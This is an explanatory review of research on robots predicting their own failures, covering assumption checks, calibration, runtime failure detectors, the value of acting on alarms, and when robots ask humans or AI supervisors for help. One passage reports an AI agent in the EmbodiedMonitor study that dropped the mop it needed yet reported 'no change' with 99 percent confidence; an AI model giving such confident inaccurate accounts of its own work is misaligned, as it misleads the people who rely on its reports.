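In the charger task, the correlation between the rate of violations and completion time was between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. For this task and the Sawyer arm, the method could often separate successes from failures before or soon after the start, because the cameras covered the whole scene and the checks detected a bad image before it did any harm. The grid robot sensed only its immediate surroundings, so it had to move around before the method could make this distinction. By halfway through the allotted time, AUROC was high for all three. Checks on assumptions gave earlier warnings than progress measures, which took time to accumulate evidence. After a task, the actual completion time supplies new values of η for later runs.

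The method takes a lot of work. The charger robot's decision programs came to about 1,100 lines of code and the assessment to more than 2,700. Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated agent can depend on a very large number of assumptions and that nobody can know in advance which will matter. A broken assumption also doesn't always cause failure, since the doughnut truck could still succeed if the gang's motorcycles break down. Learning η from experience partly addresses this problem. As for the number of assumptions, Cao and colleagues found that a subset of checks can be enough. In the charger task, the sensor checks alone did nearly as well as the full set, though another robot might need different ones.

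### A second model that corrects the first

In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich measured the AUROC and calibration of these predictions for the charger robot and the Sawyer arm, pooling predictions from throughout the runs. They sorted the predictions into ten bins by stated probability and measured the gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each bin. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error, which was 24.4 percent for the Sawyer arm.

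They then trained a second-level model to estimate whether the first prediction, success or failure, was correct. It uses four inputs:

- the average distance to the most similar past moments
- the probability the first model gave to its own prediction
- the time used so far as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task already complete

| Method | Charger: AUROC | Charger: calibration error | Sawyer: AUROC | Sawyer: calibration error |
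|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First model with extra training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| First model with Platt calibration | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Second-level model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Platt calibration fits a curve that converts predicted probabilities into more realistic ones. It hardly changes their order, so AUROC stays about the same. The second-level model's AUROC figures aren't comparable with the others, although the model appears to improve both measures, especially for the Sawyer arm. In the first three rows, AUROC measures how well a method separates successful runs from failed ones. In the last row, it measures how well the method separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, a different and possibly easier task. A fair comparison would first combine the two models. If the first predicts success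 and the second gives that prediction a 20 percent chance of being right, the combined chance of success is 20 percent. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich leave combining the models to future work.

The Sawyer data also contain 13,844 moments but apparently come from only about 60 runs. Moments from the same run resemble one another, and the paper doesn't specify whether they were kept together when the data were split. If they weren't, the second-level model's performance may come partly from recognising runs in its training data.

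Even so, the better calibration is a real improvement, and Platt calibration achieves it too, at least on data like those it trained on.

### When the agent's model is wrong

An agent that judges a plan with the same model that produced it can be confidently wrong, and running more simulations won't correct the model's errors. If the doughnut truck's map shows a collapsed bridge as intact, the truck will cross it safely in all 10,000 simulated deliveries.

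Assumption tracking can fail in a similar way. In one run, Cao and colleagues damaged the charger robot's wheel after 60 seconds, so the robot drove in circles. The checks detected violations, but the wheel's drift was more than twice as strong as any in the training runs, and the robot kept predicting success for a long time. In another run, a person moved each block just as the Sawyer arm reached for it. The check for moving objects malfunctioned, and the predictor that used only assumption checks forecast success for a full minute. Predictors that included progress measures detected the problem within 30 to 40 seconds because the arm was making no progress.

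The best reply to this objection is that a robot that compares its predictions with what it observes can detect an error in its model that no engineer foresaw, as the Jackal did with the sandbags. But it can detect only errors that affect the variables it monitors. The simulated delivery agent monitored craters within its field of view, so it could reassess before driving into them. The Jackal monitored its own position, so although its camera detected the box and added it to the world model, the reassessment began only when the robot had fallen too far behind its predicted position. A cracked gripper or an overheating motor would not trigger a reassessment until it changed the robot's movement.

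A surprise also doesn't show what is wrong with the model. Unless the agent can correct the error, the new simulation repeats it. In the laboratory, the Jackal used its camera to read printed tags on the obstacles, which identified what to add to the model. Without tags, a robot might detect an object but be unable to determine whether it was cardboard, which it could push aside, or concrete.

Recent systems address parts of this problem. In *iAm.md* (2026), an AI agent that programs a robot keeps a document describing the robot's body and abilities, and turns failures into checks that it reuses on later requests. With the document, the agent completed its first task in 50 minutes and succeeded in four of ten grasps. Without it, the agent failed all 19 grasps and didn't finish within its 110-minute budget. This suggests that self-knowledge helps an agent build a skill, but the comparison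 doesn't measure how accurately the agent predicts success. Other new methods, such as *VLAConf* (2026), estimate success from a robot model's internal signals instead of using simulation. The estimator in *Calibrating World Action Models* (2026) takes 1.6 milliseconds, compared with the Jackal's 46 seconds.

General-purpose AI models can also misjudge what has just happened. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) had eight models assess their own performance before, during and after tasks. In one case, an agent dropped the mop it needed to clean a stain, then reported "no change" with 99 percent confidence. In one set of reports, confidence was nearly constant but calibration was excellent. All the confidence values fell in a single bin and their average nearly matched the actual accuracy, giving a calibration error of only 0.03 percent.

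## Experiments on predicting failure from live signals

An agent can simulate its plan only if it has a model of the task, and many learned systems have none. Engineers can instead train a competency predictor to use live signals, such as camera images, planned movements or the activity inside a neural network. Some predictors learn from records of past errors, some from normal operation alone, and some from runs people have labelled as successes or failures. The choice of training data matters most when the system encounters conditions that the data did not include.

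### Predictors that learn from records of past errors

A vehicle that repeats a route can record where its perception fails. In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) did this for a camera-based pedestrian detector. They drove one route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, covering 60 km and recording about 70,000 frames. They used a laser scanner to get the reference answers instead of labelling the frames by hand.

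For each place, the method counts correct detections and errors (missed pedestrians and false detections). If k of n past observations were correct, the estimated success rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The method also calculates the probability that the true rate is below a chosen standard, then compares the expected loss from driving on with the expected loss from handing control to a person.

Suppose three of four observations at a junction were correct and the required success rate is 60 percent. The estimated success rate is 67 percent, with a 34 percent chance that the true rate is below the requirement. If wrongly driving on is as bad as handing over needlessly, the car keeps driving. If it is three times as bad, the car hands over, because 3 × 0.34 is more than 0.66, the chance that the true rate meets the requirement.

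In a place with no record, the method treats every success rate as equally likely, so the chance of falling below the 60 percent standard is 60 percent and the car hands over control. This caution comes entirely from the choice of standard. If the standard were 40 percent and both kinds of error were weighted equally, the car would drive itself through places it had never seen.

The team compared two versions. One uses all past observations near the current place, while the other uses only those from images that also look similar, so that a drive in bright sun draws on earlier sunny drives. They tested both with an older pedestrian detector and a newer one based on a neural network. Their published percentages, for a standard of 60 percent and equal costs, imply these rates:

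| Pedestrian detector | Records matched by | Handed over in frames with an error | Handed over in error-free frames | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Place | 97% | 91% | 0.53 |
| Older | Place and appearance | 71% | 49% | 0.61 |
| Neural network | Place | 86% | 80% | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Place and appearance | 72% | 62% | 0.55 |

A car that always hands over control would score 0.50, so these predictions are only slightly informative. Gurău and colleagues report that both versions led to fewer wrong decisions than always or never driving autonomously. At this standard, however, the place-only version with the older detector was wrong on 53 percent of frames, compared with 43 percent for always driving autonomously. Errors in the reference answers may partly explain the poor results, since the team suspects that the laser scanner missed some pedestrians that the neural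 network correctly found.

The place-only version can make its predictions before the trip begins, which gives a driver plenty of notice. But the decisions were unstable. In one setting, the average distance between switches was one metre, which is too short for any driver to keep taking over and handing back control.

#### Learning what errors look like

A record tied to places is no help in a new building. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning Via Introspective Perception*, addressed this by teaching a robot what its perception errors look like. Their method, CPIP, has four steps:

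1. In a training environment, a depth camera checks the distances that the robot estimates with its stereo cameras. A neural network learns which parts of an image lead to wrong estimates.
2. A second model learns which of those image parts tend to appear shortly before the robot collides or gets stuck. Its labels come from a human operator, who intervened when the robot failed.
3. In a new environment, the robot starts with a map that gives every stretch of path a small probability of failure. It updates this probability from what its cameras record there, and from any failure that happens.
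4. A planner chooses the route with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of recovering from failures.

Splitting the learning into two parts makes good use of scarce data, because perception errors are common and the depth camera labels them automatically, while collisions are rare and expensive. For comparison, the team trained a single network to predict failures directly from images. It did about as well as CPIP in the training environment but much worse in a new one.

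The update in the third step uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

new log-odds = log-odds from the image + old log-odds − starting log-odds

If the estimate for a stretch starts at 1 percent and an image gives a reading of 20 percent, the estimate rises to 20 percent. A second pass with the same reading raises it to 86 percent. The estimate can become overconfident because the formula treats the two passes as independent evidence, even though two images of the same shiny floor are nearly the same observation.

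*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, compares CPIP with a planner that only counts past failures on each stretch of a route. A four-wheeled Husky robot attempted 11 tasks in a maze and 20 across a whole floor of a building. With CPIP it completed all 31 tasks and avoided all 17 potential failures, while with the counting planner it completed 24 and avoided nine. In simulation, CPIP completed 97 percent of tasks and the counting planner 83 percent. CPIP's routes took about as long as those of a planner that knew the true failure probabilities, which suggests that false alarms caused few long detours.

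The counting planner can avoid a place only after it has failed there. CPIP can avoid a hazard without failing there first, but only if the hazard looks like one from training. In a new simulated city, CPIP predicted just over 70 percent of failures, and most of its mistakes involved causes of failure that looked very different from the training examples.

### Predictors that learn only from normal data

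Collecting examples of failure is often too dangerous, and no dataset could include every kind. Many predictors are therefore trained only on normal operation and treat departures from it as a warning.

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, apply this idea to image classifiers. Their score combines two probabilities:

chance of a correct answer ≥ (chance that the answer is correct if the image is familiar) × (chance that the image is familiar)

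The first factor is the classifier's own confidence. The second is the probability that the image is familiar, meaning similar to the images the classifier was trained on. To estimate it, engineers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on those same training images. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error lowers the second factor. Engineers then adjust the score until its average on familiar images held back from training matches the classifier's accuracy on them. If the classifier is 95 percent confident and the image has a 40 percent chance of being familiar, the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, or 38 percent. This is a lower bound because it leaves out the chance that the classifier is right about an unfamiliar image.

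In one test, a classifier trained on pictures of an uninhabited moon also had to process pictures of an inhabited one. PaRCE separated correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but was worse at separating them from misclassified familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.87. To catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar images, it would also have to warn on 8 percent of the correctly classified familiar images, and this would rise to 59 percent if it had to catch 95 percent of the familiar errors.

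An ensemble, which compares the answers of several classifiers, had the opposite strengths, scoring 0.93 on familiar errors and 0.79 on unfamiliar images. On German speed-limit signs, PaRCE did no better than the classifier's own confidence, even though the test included a 20 km/h sign absent from training. A robot can also use such scores for parts of an image. The planner in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) avoids regions with low estimated competency, and backs up and turns away if no safe path is left.

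#### Unfamiliar observations

Robot arms pose a further problem because many of them use generative policies, which draw each plan at random from a range of possibilities. Such a policy plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. Two very different plans for the same scene can both be good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, describe a detector for such policies called FAIL-Detect. It works in four steps:

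1. A network learns from successful demonstrations to convert each observation, made up of camera images and the robot's position, into random noise. Familiar observations become ordinary bell-curve noise, while unfamiliar ones tend to produce larger values. The score is the sum of the squared values.
2. The robot makes further successful runs, and software records the score at every moment.
3. Conformal prediction turns these recordings into an alarm threshold that changes over the run.
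4. In use, the alarm sounds as soon as the score crosses the threshold for that moment.

The team tried several other scores in the first step. They evaluated the detectors on 2,000 simulated runs and 50 real ones. The four simulated tasks included putting a square on a peg and handing over a hammer. The tasks on the real two-armed robot were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the robot. These averages use the best score for each setting, so an operator who has to choose a score in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

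The alarms often coincided with a visible mishap, such as the square slipping from the gripper. An alarm at that moment can stop the robot from continuing with an empty gripper, but it is too late to prevent the slip.

#### Inconsistent plans and layered monitors

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which monitors the robot's plans instead of how familiar the scene is. Each new plan overlaps with the previous one, so software can compare the two over the period they share. Consecutive plans may differ by chance, so the software draws a batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the two batches. It adds up these distances over the run to get a measure Agia calls STAC. The alarm threshold is the total that 95 percent of successful calibration runs stay below.

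STAC detects erratic behaviour, such as wavering between the left and right side of an obstacle. It can miss a robot that steadily puts an object in the wrong place or stops moving. Sentinel therefore has a second layer, in which a general-purpose AI model such as GPT-4o receives the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and assesses whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, but a stalled robot is usually less urgent than one moving erratically. Sentinel raises an alarm if either layer does.

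In simulated tests where most failures were of the calm kind, STAC alone caught 44 percent and both layers together caught 93 percent. Agia also tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot that had to push a chair under a table. The test used ten successful and ten failed runs, and the threshold was set using ten other successful runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time to alarm |
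|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Both layers | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

The layers clearly complement each other, but ten failures are too few for a precise detection rate. Even a system that misses a quarter of all failures would catch ten in a row about 6 percent of the time. The times are measured from the start of each run, so they aren't lead times. Agia states that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and isn't designed to predict them.

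Xu and colleagues got worse results with STAC. In nearly all their simulated settings, its alarms came after an average successful run would have finished. They tested it without the second layer, but the fixed threshold probably explains much of the delay. For example, if the threshold is 20 because 95 percent of successful runs end with a total below that, a failing run that adds two points per second takes ten seconds to trigger the alarm, even if successful runs have only three points by then. A threshold that changes over time could catch the failure sooner. STAC also took 1.45 seconds per step to compute in their tests, compared with about 0.04 for the noise-based score.

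#### Requiring two warnings

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, which predicts failure by combining the unfamiliarity of the robot's observations with its uncertainty about what to do next. FIPER measures unfamiliarity by training a network on successful runs to copy the output of another network, whose settings are random and fixed. The trained network copies poorly on observations unlike those in the runs, so the gap between the two outputs is the unfamiliarity score.

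To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of plans and computes their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups. If half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, they vary widely but their entropy is low, because each plan clearly belongs to one option. Plans scattered between the two routes have high entropy.

FIPER adds up each score over a short recent period and raises an alarm only when both totals cross their thresholds. Engineers set both thresholds the same way as for FAIL-Detect. In tests on five simulated and real environments, FIPER was more accurate than existing methods and raised alarms earlier.

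Sentinel raises an alarm when either of its two signals is triggered, while FIPER requires both. If each signal gives a false alarm in 5 percent of successful runs, requiring only one could produce a false-alarm rate of up to 10 percent, while requiring both keeps the rate at or below 5 percent. But a system that requires both misses every failure that triggers only one. For example, if a robot confidently grasps the wrong object in an unfamiliar kitchen, its plans may have low entropy, and FIPER would not raise an alarm even if the other signal detected that the kitchen was unfamiliar.

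### Predictors that learn from labelled successes and failures

With recordings of failures, engineers can train a predictor to tell them from successes. Researchers have done this with disengagements, the moments in road tests when control passes from a self-driving car's automation to the safety driver. *SAFE* (2025) applies the idea to vision-language-action models, general-purpose robot policies such as π0. The method assumes that such a model's internal activity changes in similar ways when different tasks go wrong.

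1. The robot attempts several tasks, and people label each complete run as a success or a failure. They don't need to mark when it went wrong.
2. At every step, software records the activity of the model's last layer before the model converts it into movements.
3. A small network turns this activity into a number and adds up the numbers over the run. Training raises the totals for failed runs and lowers them for successful ones.
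4. Conformal prediction sets a threshold for each moment, using successful runs of the training tasks.

The added computation takes less than a millisecond per step. The team tested SAFE in simulation with three models. They also tested it on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. For each real task they collected 30 successes and 30 failures, 780 runs in total. In each test they kept some tasks out of training, including three of the 13 on the real arm.

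In one set of simulated runs, successful runs stopped when the robot finished but failed ones continued to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would have separated them perfectly. The team corrected this by comparing scores at the time when each task's shortest run ended. On the training tasks, one version of SAFE reached an average AUROC of 0.81 in simulation and 0.87 on the real arm. These figures may be slightly too high, because the team also used runs of those tasks to choose the detector's settings.

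People watched videos of failed simulated runs and marked when they would have taken over, as a reference for measuring lead time. SAFE often raised its alarm earlier. With one model, it predicted 40 percent of the failures after the first step, using a threshold that allowed false alarms in 15 percent of successful runs. The robot has barely moved at that point, so these alarms must be based on the instruction and the starting scene. They amount to forecasts that the task will be hard, and they give the longest possible lead time. Some other failures gave no warning, because the robot seemed to be doing well until time ran out.

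### What happens in conditions absent from the earlier data

One of Agia's simulated experiments measured the difference between unfamiliarity and incompetence. Two mobile robots had to close a box. They usually succeeded with boxes like those in training and sometimes succeeded with boxes of altered sizes. Agia compared STAC with a detector that measures how far the policy's internal description of the scene is from its descriptions in successful runs. This detector resembles MindfuL's search for similar stored images.

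| | Familiar boxes | Altered boxes | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy succeeded | 91% | 41% | 67% |
| Scene-similarity detector: failures caught | 25% | 100% | 94% |
| Scene-similarity detector: false alarms | 2% | 100% | 30% |
| STAC: failures caught | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| STAC: false alarms | 6% | 7% | 6% |

The scene-similarity detector raised an alarm in every run with the altered boxes, including the successes, so its alarms in those runs did not help predict failure. It missed three-quarters of the failures with the familiar boxes because nothing about the scene was unusual. Its figures for all runs look respectable only because it distinguished altered boxes from familiar ones, and most failures happened with the altered boxes.

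STAC worked about equally well on both sets, since inconsistent plans are a sign of trouble with any box. But its performance can depend on the model controlling the robot. *SAFE* tested STAC on two vision-language-action models in the same simulator, and the AUROC was above 0.8 for one and slightly below 0.5 for the other. The tests sampled only ten plans at a time, which may have weakened STAC, but the same limit applied to both models.

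Thresholds may also stop working in new conditions, even when the score is still somewhat informative. In one real task, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and in the other they replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. Most detectors got worse with thresholds from familiar conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds calibrated on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to supervise those runs before the detector is ready. The team notes that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a warning, though an operator who only wants a folded towel would still count those warnings as false alarms.

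Labelled failures help with new tasks, though less than the results on training tasks suggest. *SAFE*'s AUROC fell from 0.87 on training tasks to 0.64 on new ones on the real arm, but only from 0.81 to 0.78 in simulation. The team suggests that failures on the real arm were more varied, so the internal activity during them had less in common. The noise-based score from FAIL-Detect, adapted to use both successes and failures, scored only 0.52 on the new real tasks, which is close to chance. The promised limit on false alarms also did not hold for new tasks in three of the five test settings, including the real arm.

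## Experiments on what happens after a warning

A failure predictor can score well on every detection measure without improving the robot's results. A warning helps only if the response to it, from a person, a script or another model, leads to a better result than letting the robot continue. To measure that, researchers have to compare results from the same situation with and without the response.

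### Whether acting on an alarm pays

Simulators make this comparison possible because they can save a run and replay it from any point. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this with two vision-language-action models on tabletop tasks. It saved the state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps, restored each state several times and tested two responses. The first let the policy continue. The second ran a fixed script that froze the arm, sometimes lowered and released the held object, pulled the arm back and returned control to the policy. A moment counted as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from there was at least 50 percent.

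One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, failed in 66 of 481 runs in the main test. Only 14 of those failures had any recoverable moment if the policy continued. Adding the script as a second option raised the number to 34. In the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm would probably not have helped, because neither response was likely to work at any saved moment. The chance to recover typically ended early, around step 64 of 220. With a deliberately weakened version of the model, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

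The team then calculated the value of a simpler response, which is to stop the robot, reset the scene and try again. They counted each reset as one unit of loss and assumed that the time spent on a typical successful run counts as a tenth of a unit. A failing run that continues to the time limit wastes 0.23 units. Stopping it at the first step saves only those 0.23 units, because it needs a reset anyway. Stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes about 1.24 units, for the reset and the new attempt.

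In 100 runs with about 14 failures, a perfect detector would therefore save about 3.1 units, enough to offset two or three needless resets, so the break-even false-alarm rate is about 3 percent. One real monitor sounded an alarm when the gripper had hardly moved for a while. It caught 88 percent of failures, but on average only at step 133. This left less time to save, so its break-even rate was only 1 percent. Its actual false-alarm rate was 7 percent, and acting on its alarms lost more units than ignoring them.

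Five standard measures of detection and timing, applied to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, gave 75 results, of which 61 were favourable to the monitors. But acting on the alarms did not reliably cost less than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations. When the team chose thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, five of eight configurations raised no alarms in the test. The results were better where failures were common. On the weakened models, a monitor built like *SAFE* lowered costs in three of six tests.

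These results depend on how serious a failure is. All 262 failures in the study were runs that reached the time limit, and nothing broke. If each failure also did damage equivalent to about 0.6 of a reset, and the alarm always prevented that damage, the gripper monitor would break even by the same formula. The damage from a robot that handles glassware could easily exceed that.

### How people use a confidence report

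Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether a robot's report on its own proficiency before a task helps people decide what to do. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive itself, switch at any time or abort. The map showed only the robot's surroundings and the places it had already explored. Falling into a crater ended the task. Each participant earned a bonus, which was reduced slightly for every step driven by hand, more for an abort and most for a failure.

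In some groups of tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The report was based on 100 simulated runs for some participants, scored with the outcome assessment from the doughnut-truck work, and was random for others. Everyone also did tasks without a report. Some participants had a robot that drove well, and others had one that chose its moves at random about half the time.

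Participants failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. The paper calls the effect moderate and gives a Cramér's V of 0.22, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. But its chi-squared statistic of 19.8 for 904 tasks implies a value of about 0.15, which is small. Participants also aborted more tasks when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures were probably aborted tasks. Aborting a hopeless task is still a sensible use of a warning, and participants lost fewer points for aborting than for crashing.

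Informed reports did not significantly raise participants' trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25), while better driving raised both by at least one standard deviation. This isn't necessarily a fault in the reports, since an accurate report about a robot that performs poorly should lower trust.

The effect on behaviour was clearer. Participants drove more of the way themselves after a "bad" or "very bad" report and left more to the robot after a better one. They tended to follow the report even when it was inaccurate or random. They had little to check it against, and an operator watching a distant robot on a screen may have just as little. A poorly calibrated predictor could therefore do more harm than no predictor.

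Conlon and colleagues gave their reports only before each task, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to reports updated during the task.

### Learning how much autonomy to use

Under the handover rule, a robot decides when to call for help during a task by comparing its chance of failure with the human's, but both vary by situation. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns from people's reactions how much autonomy to use in each situation. The paper's main example has four levels of autonomy.

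| Level | What the human does | Feedback to the system |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified | Approves or refuses each action beforehand | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | Override or no override |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None |

The system estimates how likely each kind of feedback is in each situation. It then plans its actions and its level of autonomy together to minimize the total penalty, which includes the human's effort. In an invented example, asking for approval carries a penalty of 2 points, acting under supervision carries 1, and an override adds 5. Ignoring refusals, acting under supervision has a lower expected penalty than asking when the chance of an override is below 20 percent, because 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. A delivery robot might learn to ask before it crosses a busy road but to open a familiar door under supervision.

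The system can learn how people react at a new level only by trying it. It needs a person's permission before trying a level it has not been allowed to use. Basich and colleagues also recommend tighter initial limits where a failure would be serious. They report that the method worked in simulated robot delivery and driving, and they integrated it with a prototype self-driving car.

The choice of feedback has two drawbacks. Once a robot reaches unsupervised operation, it gets no more corrections from people, even if conditions change. Also, an override reflects what a person expected to happen, and that expectation may be wrong, so a nervous supervisor could teach a robot to ask for help it doesn't need.

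### Learning when to ask for help

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), Jiang, Paris and colleagues rely on mission results instead of the human's opinion. Their robot explores unfamiliar terrain, and a remote supervisor can help by marking a point on the map for it to drive to. They trained a neural network to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make if a person helps. The training data came from 134 simulated missions, with simulated human help based partly on recordings of 27 real operators.

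The same network learns when to send a request through reinforcement learning. It gains a point for each step in which the robot explores new ground and loses one for each step in which the robot doesn't. It gains between 6 and 11 points for a request that leads to help and progress. If nobody responds to a request, the network loses a point if the robot makes progress anyway and gains one if the robot stays stuck. In tests, the network sent requests most often when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to be able to help.

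The team then tested the network with a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in an outdoor area. Twenty people, most of them novices, each supervised it for three ten-minute sessions. They also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time. In one session they got no alerts. In another, an alert appeared when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, the network triggered the alerts.

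| | No alerts | Simple alerts | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Average time from alert to renewed exploration | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14 percent more with learned requests than with simple alerts, and the supervisors reported less work. Recovery time, trust and the perceived usefulness of alerts did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that better-chosen requests can improve a mission, although it comes from one task and a small group.

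Part of the benefit seems to come from predicting whether help will work. In simulation with novice-like helpers, the robot explored 217 square metres with the full network and 199 with a version that had not learned the two predictions. Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

#### How much notice a person needs

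Recovery took 11 to 14 seconds on average in the Spot experiment. The standard deviations were nearly as large as the averages, so some recoveries took much longer. These times include the supervisor's reaction, the choice of a point on the map and the robot's response.

A stuck robot loses only time while it waits, but one moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 16 metres in 11 seconds. With the six-metre obstacle range from the MindfuL experiment, a moving robot would have to stop before asking.

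Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy with the photographs. But they received one or two alerts a minute, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly someone would respond to the first alert in a week. Ten minutes is also too short to reveal much about alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding when alarms are frequent. Jiang and colleagues list alert fatigue among the risks of asking too often.

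#### Whether AI models know when to ask

A general-purpose AI model could also make the decision, but current evidence is discouraging. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested six open models on simulated robot failures with known causes. The right repair adds 1 penalty point, a wrong one adds 10, and a question adds 3. A scripted "human" answers with the right cause 80 percent of the time. Under this scoring, a robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59 percent chance of being right. The threshold rises to 82 percent if a question adds only 1 point, and the robot should never ask if a question adds 10.

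The models asked questions at about the same rate regardless of the cost assigned to a question. The layout of the prompt had more influence. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving the option "cannot be determined" from last to first in the list reduced how often the models chose it from 78–100 percent to 0–6 percent. When the models asked, their diagnoses were right 70 to 81 percent of the time, about as often as the scripted human was.

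Some questions were also unnecessary. When an object slipped from the gripper, a small classifier could identify the cause from force sensors with 99 percent accuracy, while no classifier exceeded 55 percent using camera images. Given the force readings as text, four of the six models diagnosed the cause better than a baseline that always guessed the most common one. Pathak and Krishna recommend deciding whether to ask based on measured accuracy and stated costs instead of the model's own confidence.

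### Human and automatic timing

A system that learns from overrides relies on people intervening at the right moments. *EQC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives examples where people would not have done so. EqC is a robot controller that starts with a random plan and improves it in a few steps, each meant to raise a score called energy. An alarm sounds if, for three plans in a row, the rise in energy departs too far from the pattern set by the training demonstrations.

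The team showed experienced operators videos of successful and failed runs, without the controller's signal, and the operators marked when they would have intervened. In two of the four cases in the paper, they wanted to intervene after an imperfect sleeve fold or a toppled block, but no alarm sounded and the robot recovered on its own. In the other two, a gripper was pinning down a sleeve or failing to release a block. The alarm sounded while the operators preferred to wait, and both runs failed.

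Four selected cases show that people can intervene too early or too late, but not how often they do. The operators were also marking videos, not taking over a moving robot. A recovery also does not prove that an early intervention would have been a mistake. If the robot had a 30 percent chance of failing and failure would have had serious consequences, taking over could have been the right decision even though this run ended well.

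A second experiment compared human and automatic triggers for collecting training data. A controller trained on 18 demonstrations ran until either a skilled operator or the automatic alarm triggered a takeover. An expert then finished the task by remote control, and the team added the recording to the training data. Both methods started from the same controller and collected the same number of recordings. The success rates are averages over three repetitions of 20 trials each.

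| Task | Recordings added | Success before | Success after human-triggered takeovers | Success after alarm-triggered takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 30 | 0% | 58% | 97% |
| Folding a garment | 12 | 30% | 55% | 98% |

The large difference suggests that the alarm went off at moments that were more useful for retraining. The team measured success only after retraining, so the result doesn't show that the alarm prevented more runs from failing while the robot was working.

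The alarm detected 42 of 44 failed runs on the real robot, missing two in which the robot folded a garment too far upwards. That count does not include false alarms. In simulation, where Zhang and colleagues measured both detections and false alarms, the alarm caught 78 percent of failures and sounded in 8.5 percent of successful runs.

### When another machine responds

The same team replaced the human expert with an AI agent based on GPT-6 Astra. The agent studied the 18 original demonstrations and practised on the physical robot until it could fold the garment almost every time. It then practised taking over halfway through the task. After retraining on six of the agent's recoveries, the controller succeeded in all 20 test runs. The same starting controller had reached only a 45 percent success rate after retraining on six human recoveries. This is a single comparison, but it shows that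 an AI agent can respond to a warning in place of a person.

That agent had rehearsed the task. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, tested a supervisor without such practice in 200 simulated kitchen scenes. Their system, RoboHarness-Zero, leaves a trained robot policy from Xiaomi in control and has GPT-6 Astra check on it:

1. The policy receives the whole instruction and usually works for eight seconds of simulated time before each check.
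2. Astra looks at camera images and judges whether the current step is progressing. If it has stalled, Astra can reword the instruction, for example by telling the robot to fetch the peeler with the green handle.
3. After two failed physical attempts, such as missed grasps, Astra may move the robot itself for a limited time. A dropped object or an unsafe motion can justify an earlier takeover.
4. Astra returns control to the policy.

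The team ran the policy alone, then repeated the same scenes with Astra, with a second model called GPT-6.1 Sol, and with a program that only repeated the original instruction every eight seconds.

| | All 200 scenes | 115 scenes the policy solved alone | 85 scenes it failed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction repeated, no supervisor | 113 | 96 | 17 |
| Supervised by Sol | 126 | 103 | 23 |
| Supervised by Astra | 141 | 104 | 37 |

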